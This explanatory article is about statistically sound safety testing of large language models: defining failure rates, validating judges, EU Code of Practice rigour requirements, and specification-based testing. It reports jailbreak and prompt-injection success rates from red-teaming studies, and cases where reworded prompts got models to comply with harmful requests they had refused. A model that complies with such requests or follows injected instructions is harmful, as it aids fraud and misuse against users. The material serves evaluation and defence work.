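# Well-founded methods for testing the safety of large language models

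## What separates a testing method from an ad hoc check

A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, estimating which piece is likely to come next. It usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which their developers train to help with most requests and refuse some. A safety test is a procedure for giving a model inputs, judging its outputs, and reporting how often or how badly it does something unsafe. Developers use safety tests when deciding whether to release a model, and researchers use them to compare models. In Europe, the regulator has started asking about them too.

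Some of these tests deserve much more trust than others, depending mostly on whether anyone can explain what the final score means and whether someone else could reproduce it.

### Prompt, response, judge, score

A safety test has four parts. The prompt is the text sent to the model, and the response is the text the model returns. A judge decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a simple rule (such as a search for the words "I can't help") or another language model. The score summarizes the verdicts, usually as a failure rate, which is the share of responses, or of prompts, on which the model fails.

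In an invented example, a company claims that its assistant refuses to help with phishing messages, emails that imitate a bank or an employer to steal a password. A tester writes 200 prompts that ask for such help in different ways and collects 10 responses to each, because the answers vary. If 40 of the 2,000 responses give help, the true failure rate is 2%. But the tester sees only how many responses the judge flagged, on these prompts and with this week's version of the assistant.

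*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) analyzes AIR 2024, a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people reuse to compare models. AIR 2024's risk categories come from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. A language model wrote most of the prompts, and people reviewed them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged each response, giving 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 1 for a refusal. The score is the percentage of responses that got a 1.

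### The ad hoc check

An ad hoc check has the same four parts, but nobody has specified them. Suppose an employee of the company spends an afternoon typing in phishing requests, reads the responses, and tells the team that the assistant seems safe. The employee may be right. But if each response has an independent 2% chance of failure, 20 tries will turn up no failures about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). So two people can test the same assistant honestly, and one may find no failures while the other finds an alarming one, without their results contradicting each other.

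The result depends partly on luck, but also on one person's idea of how a fraudster writes. The tester might count a half-hearted refusal followed by a usable draft as a refusal early in the afternoon and as a failure later. When the company updates the assistant next month, nobody can repeat the same check to find out whether the assistant has improved or got worse.

A testing method specifies in writing, before the results come in, what counts as a failure, where the prompts come from, how many responses to collect, and which claim the result would support. The description has to be detailed enough for another team to follow. Size and automation alone don't turn an ad hoc check into a method. If a script sends a model 50,000 prompts from a web forum and scores the answers with a keyword search that nobody has checked, the test is still ad hoc.

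### What the EU Code means by rigour

The European Union has published an official definition of good testing in the Safety and Security chapter of its code of practice for AI companies. Independent experts drafted the code to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. When the code came out in July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

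*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, includes a chapter whose signatories commit to evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". To meet its definition of this rigour, an evaluation must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. In the phishing test, this covers whether 200 prompts are enough, whether the judge's mistakes distort the count, and whether the prompts had leaked into the assistant's training data. The drafters give eleven examples of how a team may show internal validity. Several are statistical, such as using large enough samples and measuring statistical power (the chance that a test of a given size detects a real difference).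 Others concern procedure, including controlling for confounding variables, keeping test items out of training, rerunning the evaluation under different conditions, reading the outputs in detail, and either blinding the human annotators or reporting how far they agree. A few concern the model, including techniques to measure or reduce its ability to evade oversight.

External validity means that the results represent the model's behaviour outside the test. The phishing team would have to show that its 200 prompts are a fair guide to what a fraudster could get out of the assistant. The examples for this requirement are much weaker. A team may document the test environment and how it differs from the real world, and show that the environment is diverse. This documentation is useful, but it does not measure how much those differences affect the results. A team could list every way its prompts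 differ from real fraud and still not know whether the true rate in use is 2% or 20%.

A test is reproducible if others get consistent results using the same input data, computational techniques, code and conditions. A team may show this through peer review or by having an independent third party repeat the test successfully. It may also use public interfaces and technical standards, or securely release its data, code and documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The last option can satisfy the regulator even if outside researchers cannot repeat the test.

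Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluation methods and risks, much longer than an ad hoc check done in an afternoon.

The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act currently presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

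The binding duties are in the Act, and the Code "does not impose obligations", according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the subject. Signing gives a provider predictability, since enforcement then focuses on whether it keeps to the Code. Providers can also comply in other ways, as *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) points out. Even adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as the Code's objectives state.

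Still, the definitions have some legal backing. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers for breaching their duties under the Act. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions were about independent external evaluations of models.

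### What published benchmarks do in practice

Two teams have gone through published benchmarks and counted how many do the things that a careful method would call for.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language model benchmarks on many topics, including safety. They started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened the titles and left 522 papers, of which 29 experts kept 445. The automatic screening had an F1 score of 84% on 50 papers labelled by hand (F1 combines wrongly kept and wrongly dropped papers). The experts filled in a fixed questionnaire on how each paper defined its subject, where its test items came from, how it scored the answers and what it claimed.

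Bean and colleagues were mainly interested in construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the abstract property, or construct, behind a test, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. More of them, 78.2%, defined the construct, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Bean and colleagues give harmlessness as an example of a contested definition, so this problem affects safety testing more than most other testing. Another weakness was the choice of test items, which 12.3% of the benchmarks took solely from readily accessible datasets and another 27.0% took partly from them.

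These percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers each coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was modest, with a mean Brennan–Prediger kappa of .524 over 30 questions. Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so random answers would score 0 and perfect agreement 1. On a yes-or-no question, .524 corresponds to the two reviewers giving the same answer about 76% of the time. It is probably easier to judge whether a paper reports a confidence interval than whether people in the field contest a definition, so the 16.0% seems more reliable than the 47.8%, although an average over 30 questions can't confirm that. Even so, it is hard to see how coding errors could have reduced a majority to 16%. The choice of papers may be a larger limitation, because the sample excludes tests that companies release without formal peer review.

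Yu and colleagues looked only at safety benchmarks, 210 of them, though not all concern language models (one, MEDFAIR, is about medical imaging). They sorted the benchmarks by the kind of risk each could detect:

- 170 of them (81%) test only known risks that the makers defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts.
- 33 search for new instances of risks that people already understand.
- 5 take up problems that are familiar elsewhere in machine learning and rarely appear in safety tests, such as the drop in performance when inputs differ from the training data.
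- 2 look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

They also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on binary outcomes (pass rates). Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give principled grounds for the levels. Nearly all the benchmarks (198) acknowledge uncertainty somewhere, mostly with a disclaimer.

The practices counted in the 81% and the 79% are not always mistakes. A test of the phishing claim should target a known risk, and a yes-or-no verdict suits a claim about refusing. But a good pass rate on a list of known risks should not be taken as evidence that the model is safe in general, because the test could not have found anything off the list. Binary scoring is also a problem for claims about harm. It counts a clumsy three-line template and a polished message to a named employee as one failure each, and a company estimating the likely damage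 would need to tell them apart.

### Six requirements

The three properties in the EU Code describe a good result, but a team about to start testing needs a list of what to decide and write down. The six requirements below draw on the Code's definitions and the gaps that the two reviews found. No standards body has adopted them in this form.

1. *A defined quantity.* The team states exactly which number the test estimates: over which prompts, with how many responses each, and under which settings. The 40 failures among the phishing responses could come from 4 prompts that fail every time or from 40 prompts that each fail once. Both give 2%, and a fraudster who can press "try again" would care about the difference.

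2. *Test inputs traceable to a specification.* A specification is a written statement of how the model should behave. If every prompt points back to a clause in it, a reader can see what the test covers and which clauses have no prompts at all. Otherwise the 200 prompts are just the ones somebody happened to think of.

3. *A validated judge.* The team compares the judge's verdicts with careful human ones on a sample, and reports how many real failures the judge catches and how many acceptable responses it wrongly flags. Small error rates matter when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses would add about 39 false failures to the 40 real ones.

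4. *Stated uncertainty.* The result comes with a range as well as a single figure, and the team says what the range allows for. Ten responses to one prompt are not worth as much as responses to ten different prompts, and a calculation that treats all 2,000 as separate evidence will usually make the range too narrow.

5. *Evidence that results carry over to real use.* Real users rephrase, argue and come back the next day. The team needs some reason to think that its figure is a guide to what happens then. Part of this is effort: Samwald and colleagues want testers to match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in earnest.

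6. *A protocol others can execute.* Another team should be able to run the test from the written description, with the same prompts, model version, settings and judge. Examples help too. Under the Code, providers give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that someone else can interpret the results independently.

The six requirements depend on one another. A narrow uncertainty range is of little use if the quantity being measured is badly defined, and a perfectly repeatable test with a bad judge will repeat the same errors. The requirements concern the quality of the evidence, so a model can still fail often on a test that meets all six. A good method is as useful for showing that a model is unsafe as for showing that it is safe.

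AIR 2024 does well on some of these and poorly on others. Its risk categories trace back to named regulations and policies, and its GPT-4o judge agreed well with people, with a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.86. But Yu and colleagues note that it gives refusal rates as single figures, such as 89%, with no confidence interval. The models face one isolated prompt at a time, and most of those prompts came from a language model rather than from users. AIR 2024 names the judge model but doesn't record all its settings. A reader can reasonably conclude that a model refused about 89% of these prompts, according to a decent judge, but would need evidence from outside the benchmark to conclude how the model behaves with the public.

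### Definitions, bounds and proofs

People who ask for well-founded tests often want them to use mathematics. A safety test can use mathematics in three distinct ways that are easy to confuse.

The most basic is a mathematical definition, which specifies what the number is. For the phishing assistant, let pᵢ be the chance that a single response to prompt i is a failure. The average failure rate over the 200 prompts is then p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀₀) / 200. Writing this down prevents many misunderstandings, but it gives no information about the assistant, since the team could have written it before the assistant existed.

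From the failures it observes, a team might conclude that the failure rate is below 3%, using a statistical procedure that gives a correct bound at least 95 times in 100. The conclusion rests on assumptions about how the tester drew the prompts and responses, and it is unreliable if they are false. Even with a failure rate below 3%, an assistant could help a fraudster once in every fifty attempts on average.

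A proof establishes that something holds for *every* input in a stated set, so it involves no sampling. Suppose the company passes the assistant's replies through a small program that deletes all web addresses of a precisely defined form. Someone could prove that no such address ever reaches the user, whatever the model writes. This guarantee is narrow, because a phishing message can ask its victim to call a phone number instead. Proving that the assistant never helps with phishing would require a formal definition of helping with phishing, and nobody has a convincing one.

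The usual mistake is to read a paper's careful equations for its metric as a guarantee, when they only define the metric. Proofs have a small place in official documents so far. Samwald and colleagues mention techniques for "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", but as one example of how to make a model safer, alongside filters and staged access. Their examples of evaluation methods are empirical, such as question sets, benchmarks, red teaming and simulations. For most safety claims about today's assistants, a clear definition and a valid statistical bound are probably the realistic goal.

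### When one failure is enough

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, either to find failures or to measure how often they occur. Unstructured testing is still worth doing to find failures, because a person with a good idea and a few hours to try it can do as well as a more structured method.

One transcript in which the assistant writes a usable phishing message proves that such failures exist, even without a sample size, a failure rate or a theory of how the tester chose the prompt. It disproves a company's claim that its assistant never helps with phishing, but not a claim that it helps in fewer than 1% of attempts. The tester does have to keep the full exchange and record the exact version of the assistant, and a second reader would have to agree that the response is a failure.

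An afternoon of testing that finds no failures, however, is weak evidence that none exist, as the 67% figure above suggests, and weaker still if the tester had little skill or was hoping for good news. Similarly, if one red team finds nine failures in model A and another finds three in model B, model B may be safer, or the second team may have been worse at finding failures.

Fixed tests can only cover behaviour that their makers thought to include. It is therefore a concern that only two of the benchmarks counted by Yu and colleagues looked for unforeseen behaviour. One used a language model to write large numbers of new tests. The other let several models interact and found herding, in which models follow one another's choices. A test of a single model would not reveal this.

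The Code allows for both kinds of work. Signatories commit to open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours" in their model evaluations. During development they also run lighter-touch evaluations, which need not meet the full standard of rigour. The results can prompt a deeper assessment, and a full one is required before the model goes on the market in any case. This arrangement seems sensible. Informal checks take so little effort that developers can run them all the time, and a surprising transcript can lead to a new clause in the specification and a family of prompts to go with it. The developer will then want to know how common the failure is, which a single transcript can't show.

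## Defining the quantity the test measures

How common a failure is depends on what the tester counts. The invented phishing assistant could help in 2% of its responses but help 18% of the fraudsters who ask ten times. Before running the test, the tester has to pick one of these figures and define it exactly. Statisticians call the defined figure the estimand, and the test result is an estimate of it.

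### From "safe" to a percentage

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) adapts a framework for measuring abstract and disputed concepts that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The framework has four levels, all of which apply to the phishing claim.

The top level is the background concept, here the loose idea that the assistant is safe. People mean many things by that, including that it protects their data and that it doesn't insult them. At the next level, the systematized concept, somebody picks one meaning and writes it down, for example that the assistant does not produce text a fraudster could send to a victim. The third level is the operational procedure, which consists of the 200 prompts, the 10 responses to each, the judge with its instructions, and the rule for turning verdicts into a score. Running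 the procedure gives the measurement, such as 40 failures in 2,000 responses.

The levels help to sort out disagreements. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish conceptual debates from operational ones. A critic who says the phishing test should also have covered phone scams is disputing the definition, so adding 5,000 more prompts about emails won't answer the complaint. The dispute is about the procedure if the critic accepts the definition but says the judge overlooked politely worded scams.

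According to Chouldechova and colleagues, red teaming studies often skip the second level. They go straight from a word like "safety" to a set of prompts, a judge and a table of rates, so nobody can say what the rates estimate. Some of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed have the same gap.

A precise definition can still be bad. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A computer could check this perfectly, but it has nothing to do with safety. A more realistic example is equating safety with refusal. An assistant that refuses to tell a worried bank customer what a phishing email looks like would raise its refusal rate without protecting anyone.

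### The probabilistic threat model

In computer security, a threat model specifies who is trying to get what from a system, under which conditions and with which resources. Chouldechova and colleagues adapt this into a probabilistic threat model, M = (s, D, C), from which a probability can be derived. It serves as the second of the four levels.

The success criterion, s, takes a prompt P and a response R and gives 1 if the response really is a failure and 0 if it isn't. ("Success" here means the attacker's success.) Chouldechova and colleagues call s an oracle because testers generally can't consult it directly. It is roughly the verdict experts would reach if they applied the written policy with unlimited care. People want to draw conclusions about s, but the test uses a judge that approximates it, often poorly.

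D is a distribution over goals, the things an attacker might ask for, and gives each goal a weight. If D weights the 200 phishing prompts equally, the result describes those 200 prompts. If D is meant to represent the phishing requests that real users send, common requests get more weight than rare ones, and the tester has to show that the 200 prompts are a reasonable sample of those requests.

C stands for the conditions, which are the attacker's constraints, resources and information. They include how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker could practise on this model or only on a different one. The target system's settings also have to be fixed, such as its standing instructions and temperature (a number that controls how randomly the model picks its words).

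With these parts in place, "how often does the assistant fail?" has an exact meaning. If L(P) is the response that system L gives to prompt P, the one-shot rate is

α = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D, under conditions C.

α is the chance that a single response to a randomly drawn request is a true failure. In the invented example, the team defines s as "the response contains a message that a fraudster could send after light editing" and gives the 200 prompts equal weight. The conditions are one message with no earlier conversation, sent through the public app with default settings. The true value of α is 2%.

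The test conditions can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety document that accompanies the release) gives an example involving prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read. The security company Gray Swan let an automated attacker make 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without Anthropic's injection detectors, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on. When Gray Swan repeated the test on the same scenarios with a stronger attacker, the order reversed, with 56.87% of attempts succeeding against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5.

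Anthropic describes this threat model as deliberately permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test and gave it many tries. Real attackers usually have neither advantage. L also included an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1. In the test with the weaker attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. None of the attacks succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% therefore measures the product with its filters and fallback, and is not the failure rate of the new model alone.

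### One response or any of K

Suppose a single response to a prompt fails with probability p. Then K independent responses to that prompt are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 2% and K = 10, this is 18.3%.

That formula is for one prompt. For the whole test, the team has to apply it to each prompt and average the results. The average depends on how the failures are spread across the prompts. The table shows three invented assistants with the same one-shot rate.

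| How failures are spread over 200 prompts | One-shot rate | Any-of-10 rate | Any-of-100 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails in 2% of responses | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| 40 prompts fail in 10% of responses, the rest never | 2% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 prompts always fail, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Repeating a prompt raises the chance of seeing a failure only if the prompt fails sometimes but not always. For a given one-shot rate, the increase is largest when all prompts are equally likely to fail. If the one-shot rate is 2%, the any-of-10 rate (the chance that a prompt fails at least once in 10 tries) can therefore be anywhere from 2% to 18.3%.

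(An individual run can land outside that range by luck. If the 40 observed failures fall on 40 different prompts, the tester sees at least one failure on 20% of prompts. With equal 2% risks the average would be about 37 prompts, because some would fail twice.)

Real models seem to lie between the extremes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four fairly small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts got different verdicts on different tries, and the rest got the same verdict all 20 times. Copyright requests accounted for much of the variation. Larsen used three labels (refusal, partial help and full help), so a prompt's verdict could change without the model ever fully complying. Some changes also came from inconsistent judging. But the equal-risk row of the table clearly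 doesn't describe these models.

The Anthropic results have the same pattern. If every attempt against Fable 5.1 had the same 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 31. Against Opus 5, less than a third as many attempts succeeded, but the attacker still broke 27 scenarios. The difference between the products is large when measured by successful attempts and small when measured by broken scenarios.

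The *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking, first published in 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a smaller example. CAISI tried five malicious tasks against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the rate over 25 attempts would have been almost 100%, so at least one task must have been much harder than the average suggests.

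Readers often can't work out the any-of-K rate from what a developer publishes, even when the developer has the data. In another of its tests, Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests 10 times each and found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 without some safeguards, refused 90.3% of the time. If the remaining 9.7% is the true one-shot rate, the any-of-10 rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 64%. Publishing the number of requests that got past the model at least once would remove most of this uncertainty.

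The spread also affects rankings. For example, assistant A might always fail on 4 of the 200 prompts and never on the others, while assistant B has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt. B's one-shot rate would be half of A's (1% against 2%), but its any-of-10 rate would be almost five times as high (9.6% against 2%). In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one attack method against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another on one attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

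Feng and colleagues explain this by modelling the per-prompt success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately 1 − c·N^(−a), where the constants c and a depend on the shape of the curve. When many prompts have rates close to zero, a is small and the success rate rises slowly with extra attempts. The fitted constants apply only to one combination of prompts, attacker, model and judge, so a team can't reuse those from someone else's test.

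### When two rates can be compared

Most people who read a failure rate want to compare it with another. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make the comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two estimands be worth comparing, and the second, measurement validity, requires that each observed rate be a sound estimate of its own estimand.

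Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part. A confidence interval would not help, because it accounts for sampling error and not for the difference in how survival was defined.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, compared success rates that measured different things. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established rival, both against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. For the rival method, they took one response per prompt. For their own, they took 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, had a scoring model pick the most promising one, and counted the prompt as a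 success if that response succeeded. This is close to counting a prompt as a success if any of its 392 responses succeeded. A prompt with only a 1% chance of success per response would yield at least one success in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The new method may well be better, but comparing these two rates doesn't establish that.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses per prompt at every setting. On the 13B model the one-shot rate stayed around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. Many prompts had become less likely to succeed on any single try, but others had moved from practically zero to slightly above it, and with 49 tries slightly above zero is often enough. So the settings that had looked most dangerous were mostly those at which retrying pays off. (On the smaller 7B model, the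 one-shot rate did rise more noticeably.)

Chouldechova and colleagues then asked how much of a published attack's success could come from repetition alone. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, counting a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method reached a success rate of 0.88, and most of the others stayed below 0.6. The baseline rate was 0.31, but it used only one response to each of the same 160 prompts, unmodified. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified prompt 50 times at a high temperature, the rate was 0.83.

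The best attack scored only five points higher than plain repetition, but the two were scored by different judges, which could account for the entire gap. An any-of-50 rule also magnifies false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, independently each time, has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the two judges to agree on most responses, but they do not treat the figures as directly comparable. The experiment does show that a one-response baseline is far too weak for an any-of-50 attack, and that a new method should have to beat simple resampling under the same judge.

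Researchers can confuse these quantities even when they study repeated sampling. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 prompts, with up to 100 responses to each. Models with similar benchmark-style scores differed by up to a factor of two in failures per response. This is a useful warning, but some of the gap may come from the change of quantity, because the benchmark-style score is calculated per prompt and gives half marks. Broadwater notes that the two metrics are not equivalent. Broadwater also concludes that three or fewer responses per prompt systematically underestimate the risk. This can't be right for the one-shot rate if, as Broadwater assumes, responses are independent and each prompt has a fixed chance of failure. Under those assumptions, fewer responses make the estimate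 noisier but not too low on average. More sampling does increase the number of prompts that have failed at least once, which is an any-of-K quantity.

Developers' own reports are hard to compare for the same reason. According to a table VentureBeat compiled in 2026, Anthropic publishes prompt injection rates for several attempt counts, while OpenAI publishes a single score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average success rate of 3.77% per attempt for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. On a Gray Swan benchmark, the rate for Fable 5.1 is 1.0% when the attacker gets 15 attempts. The attacks, scenarios and counting rules all differ, so these figures don't show which product is more robust.

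Using the same procedure to test two categories doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a model fails on 5% of fraud prompts and 1% of hate speech prompts, the fraud prompts may have been harder to refuse. But a tester can compare phishing in English with phishing in French using different prompts, as long as both sets follow the same definition.

### Casual users and persistent attackers

The one-shot rate is the right measure when a person asks once and accepts the first response, or when a company wants to know how much harmful text its product will produce. If the assistant receives 10,000 such requests a month, and they resemble the test prompts, a 2% one-shot rate means about 200 harmful responses a month, whether the failures are concentrated in a few prompts or spread across many.

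The any-of-K rate is the relevant one for a fraudster who can retry freely and needs only one good email. CAISI makes the same point about attackers who can easily retry. The right K depends on what limits the number of attempts. If the company suspends accounts after five flagged requests, an any-of-5 rate describes one account, and a fraudster with 20 accounts has up to 100 attempts. An attack through a planted email may allow very few attempts, since each one is another chance for somebody to notice.

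Persistent people also rephrase their requests. In the last row of the table, a fraudster who repeats one randomly chosen prompt ten times succeeds 2% of the time, but one who tries ten different prompts from the list has an 18.7% chance of hitting at least one of the four on which the assistant always fails. The assistant that seemed unaffected by retrying is about as exposed as the others when the attacker changes the wording. An any-of-K rate for a single fixed wording therefore probably understates the risk from determined attackers, and the team should say which kind of retrying it means.

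### What a written definition must contain

Labels such as "attack success rate" are not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use "Top-1" both for the share of goals on which at least one attempt succeeds and for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. A written definition should cover:

- the system under test, with its version, settings, filters and any other model that may answer in its place;
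- the criterion for a failure, stated separately from the judge that will apply it;
- the distribution of requests, and how the test prompts relate to it;
- what the attacker knows and can do, including whether anyone developed the attacks on the same prompts or the same model;
- the number of attempts, whether they repeat one wording or vary it, and how the verdicts combine into one figure;
- the claim or comparison that the figure is meant to support.

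For the phishing assistant, the quantity might be defined as "the probability that at least one of 10 responses to the same prompt contains a phishing message usable after light editing, averaged with equal weight over our 200 prompts". The definition would also name the version of the assistant and specify that it was tested in the public app, with default settings and a new conversation each time. Another team could then tell whether they had measured the same thing.

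The team should also keep the verdict on every response, together with its prompt and settings. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough to recompute the rates. With all 2,000 verdicts, anyone who prefers the one-shot rate can quickly calculate it.

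## Deriving test prompts from a written specification

The failure rate defined above is an average over "our 200 prompts", so it depends on where those prompts came from. A tester who writes prompts only about fake bank emails may get a different figure from one who also includes fake job offers. Software engineers deal with a similar problem by deriving test cases from a program's specification, which states what the program should do.

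### From a clause to a test case

If a specification requires a sign-up form to accept only passwords of 8 to 64 characters, a tester can sort passwords into too short, acceptable and too long. The tester can then try lengths of 7, 8, 64 and 65, because programmers often make mistakes at the boundaries. Each case can be traced to the clause and has one correct result.

The company with the phishing assistant could start the same way. One clause might prohibit the assistant from writing messages that imitate a real organization to obtain passwords, and another might require it to explain how to recognize such messages. The tester writes prompts for each clause and records which clause each prompt tests. An assistant that refuses every request would pass the tests for the first clause but fail those for the second.

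It gets harder after that, because people can phrase a request in a practically unlimited number of ways, and language has no boundary like the one between 7 and 8 characters. There is also no single correct output, since a good refusal can take thousands of forms. In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the lack of automated oracles as a key challenge in testing language models.

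### From system cards to prompts

Developers publish many statements about how their models behave, mostly in system cards. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used these statements as a specification in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. Their method, LEST, searches for prompts on which a model's behavior contradicts its documentation. They applied it to the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in three domains: mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias.

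Software first picked out relevant sections and split them into 178 candidate statements. Three researchers read each statement and voted on whether it asserted something about the model. Plans, example prompts and descriptions of a benchmark did not count. This left 56 claims, 31 about Claude and 25 about GPT-5.5.

The researchers then decided that an outsider could test only 29 of the 56 claims by sending prompts. Eighteen of the others concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that nobody outside the company could rerun, and six concerned one component, such as a filter, in isolation. No prompt could objectively confirm or contradict the last three.

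The researchers took their test prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and kept 97 that suited the three domains. They counted a claim as covered if at least two of the three researchers agreed that some prompt tested the behaviour it described, rather than just sharing its topic. The prompts covered 17 of the 29 testable claims, so even a model that refused all 97 requests would be untested on the other 12.

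Refusal is also the wrong pass criterion for many claims. One documented claim is that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so compliance would confirm it. The researchers judged that a switch from refusal to compliance would count against 11 of the 29 claims, and 9 of those 11 had prompts. The other 18 need different checks, such as whether a response is supportive or factually correct, and LEST does not yet include these.

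Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. To test whether the models would still refuse when the wording changed, Moshood and colleagues automatically generated variants using seven kinds of edit, including swapping a word for a near-synonym, adding or deleting an adjective, paraphrasing the whole request, and replacing one social group with another. Filters removed ungrammatical variants, near-duplicates and most variants whose meaning had changed too much. The researchers then gave both models the remaining 1,836 prompts.

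Three classifier models voted on each response and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt and complied with a variant. The researchers read all 312 to check whether the variant still made the original harmful request and whether the response complied with it. Only 19 cases (6.1%) met both conditions. These 19 contradicted 6 of the 9 covered refusal claims in the system cards. Moshood and colleagues report that they observed no counterexample to the other three claims, but they do not call those claims verified.

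### Why most of the flagged failures were false

In 159 of the 312 flagged cases, the variant no longer made the harmful request. But the researchers also checked a sample of 150 variants from the whole set, and 89% had kept the harmful intent. Variants that lost the harmful intent are overrepresented among the flagged cases because a model is much more likely to answer a request that has accidentally become harmless.

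The same thing will happen in any test where real failures are rare. If 10% of the prompts are accidentally harmless and the model answers all of them, while it fails on 1% of the harmful ones, about 92% of the apparent failures will be spurious.

Across the two models, there were 3,417 cases in which a model refused the original prompt and then received a variant. The classifiers judged 9.1% of these to be failures, but human review of the flagged responses lowered the rate to 0.6%. The true rate may be higher, because nobody read the responses that the classifiers had passed. Correcting for failures the classifiers missed would require human verdicts on a sample of those responses.

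### What the six contradicted claims rest on

Moshood and colleagues' published breakdown supports a weaker conclusion than the "6 of 9" figure, which suggests that the models broke most of the refusal claims in their documentation.

| Model and domain | Confirmed failures | Covered refusal claims | Claims contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, mental health and self-harm | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude, harmful and violent content | 6 | 2 | 0 |
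| Claude, fairness and bias | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, harmful and violent content | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, fairness and bias | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The number of contradicted claims depends at least as much on how the researchers mapped prompts to claims as on the models. A single confirmed failure on mental health accounts for four of the six contradicted claims, and a single failure on fairness accounts for another. Claude's six failures on violent content do not count as contradictions because they came from prompts that the researchers had not mapped to either claim.

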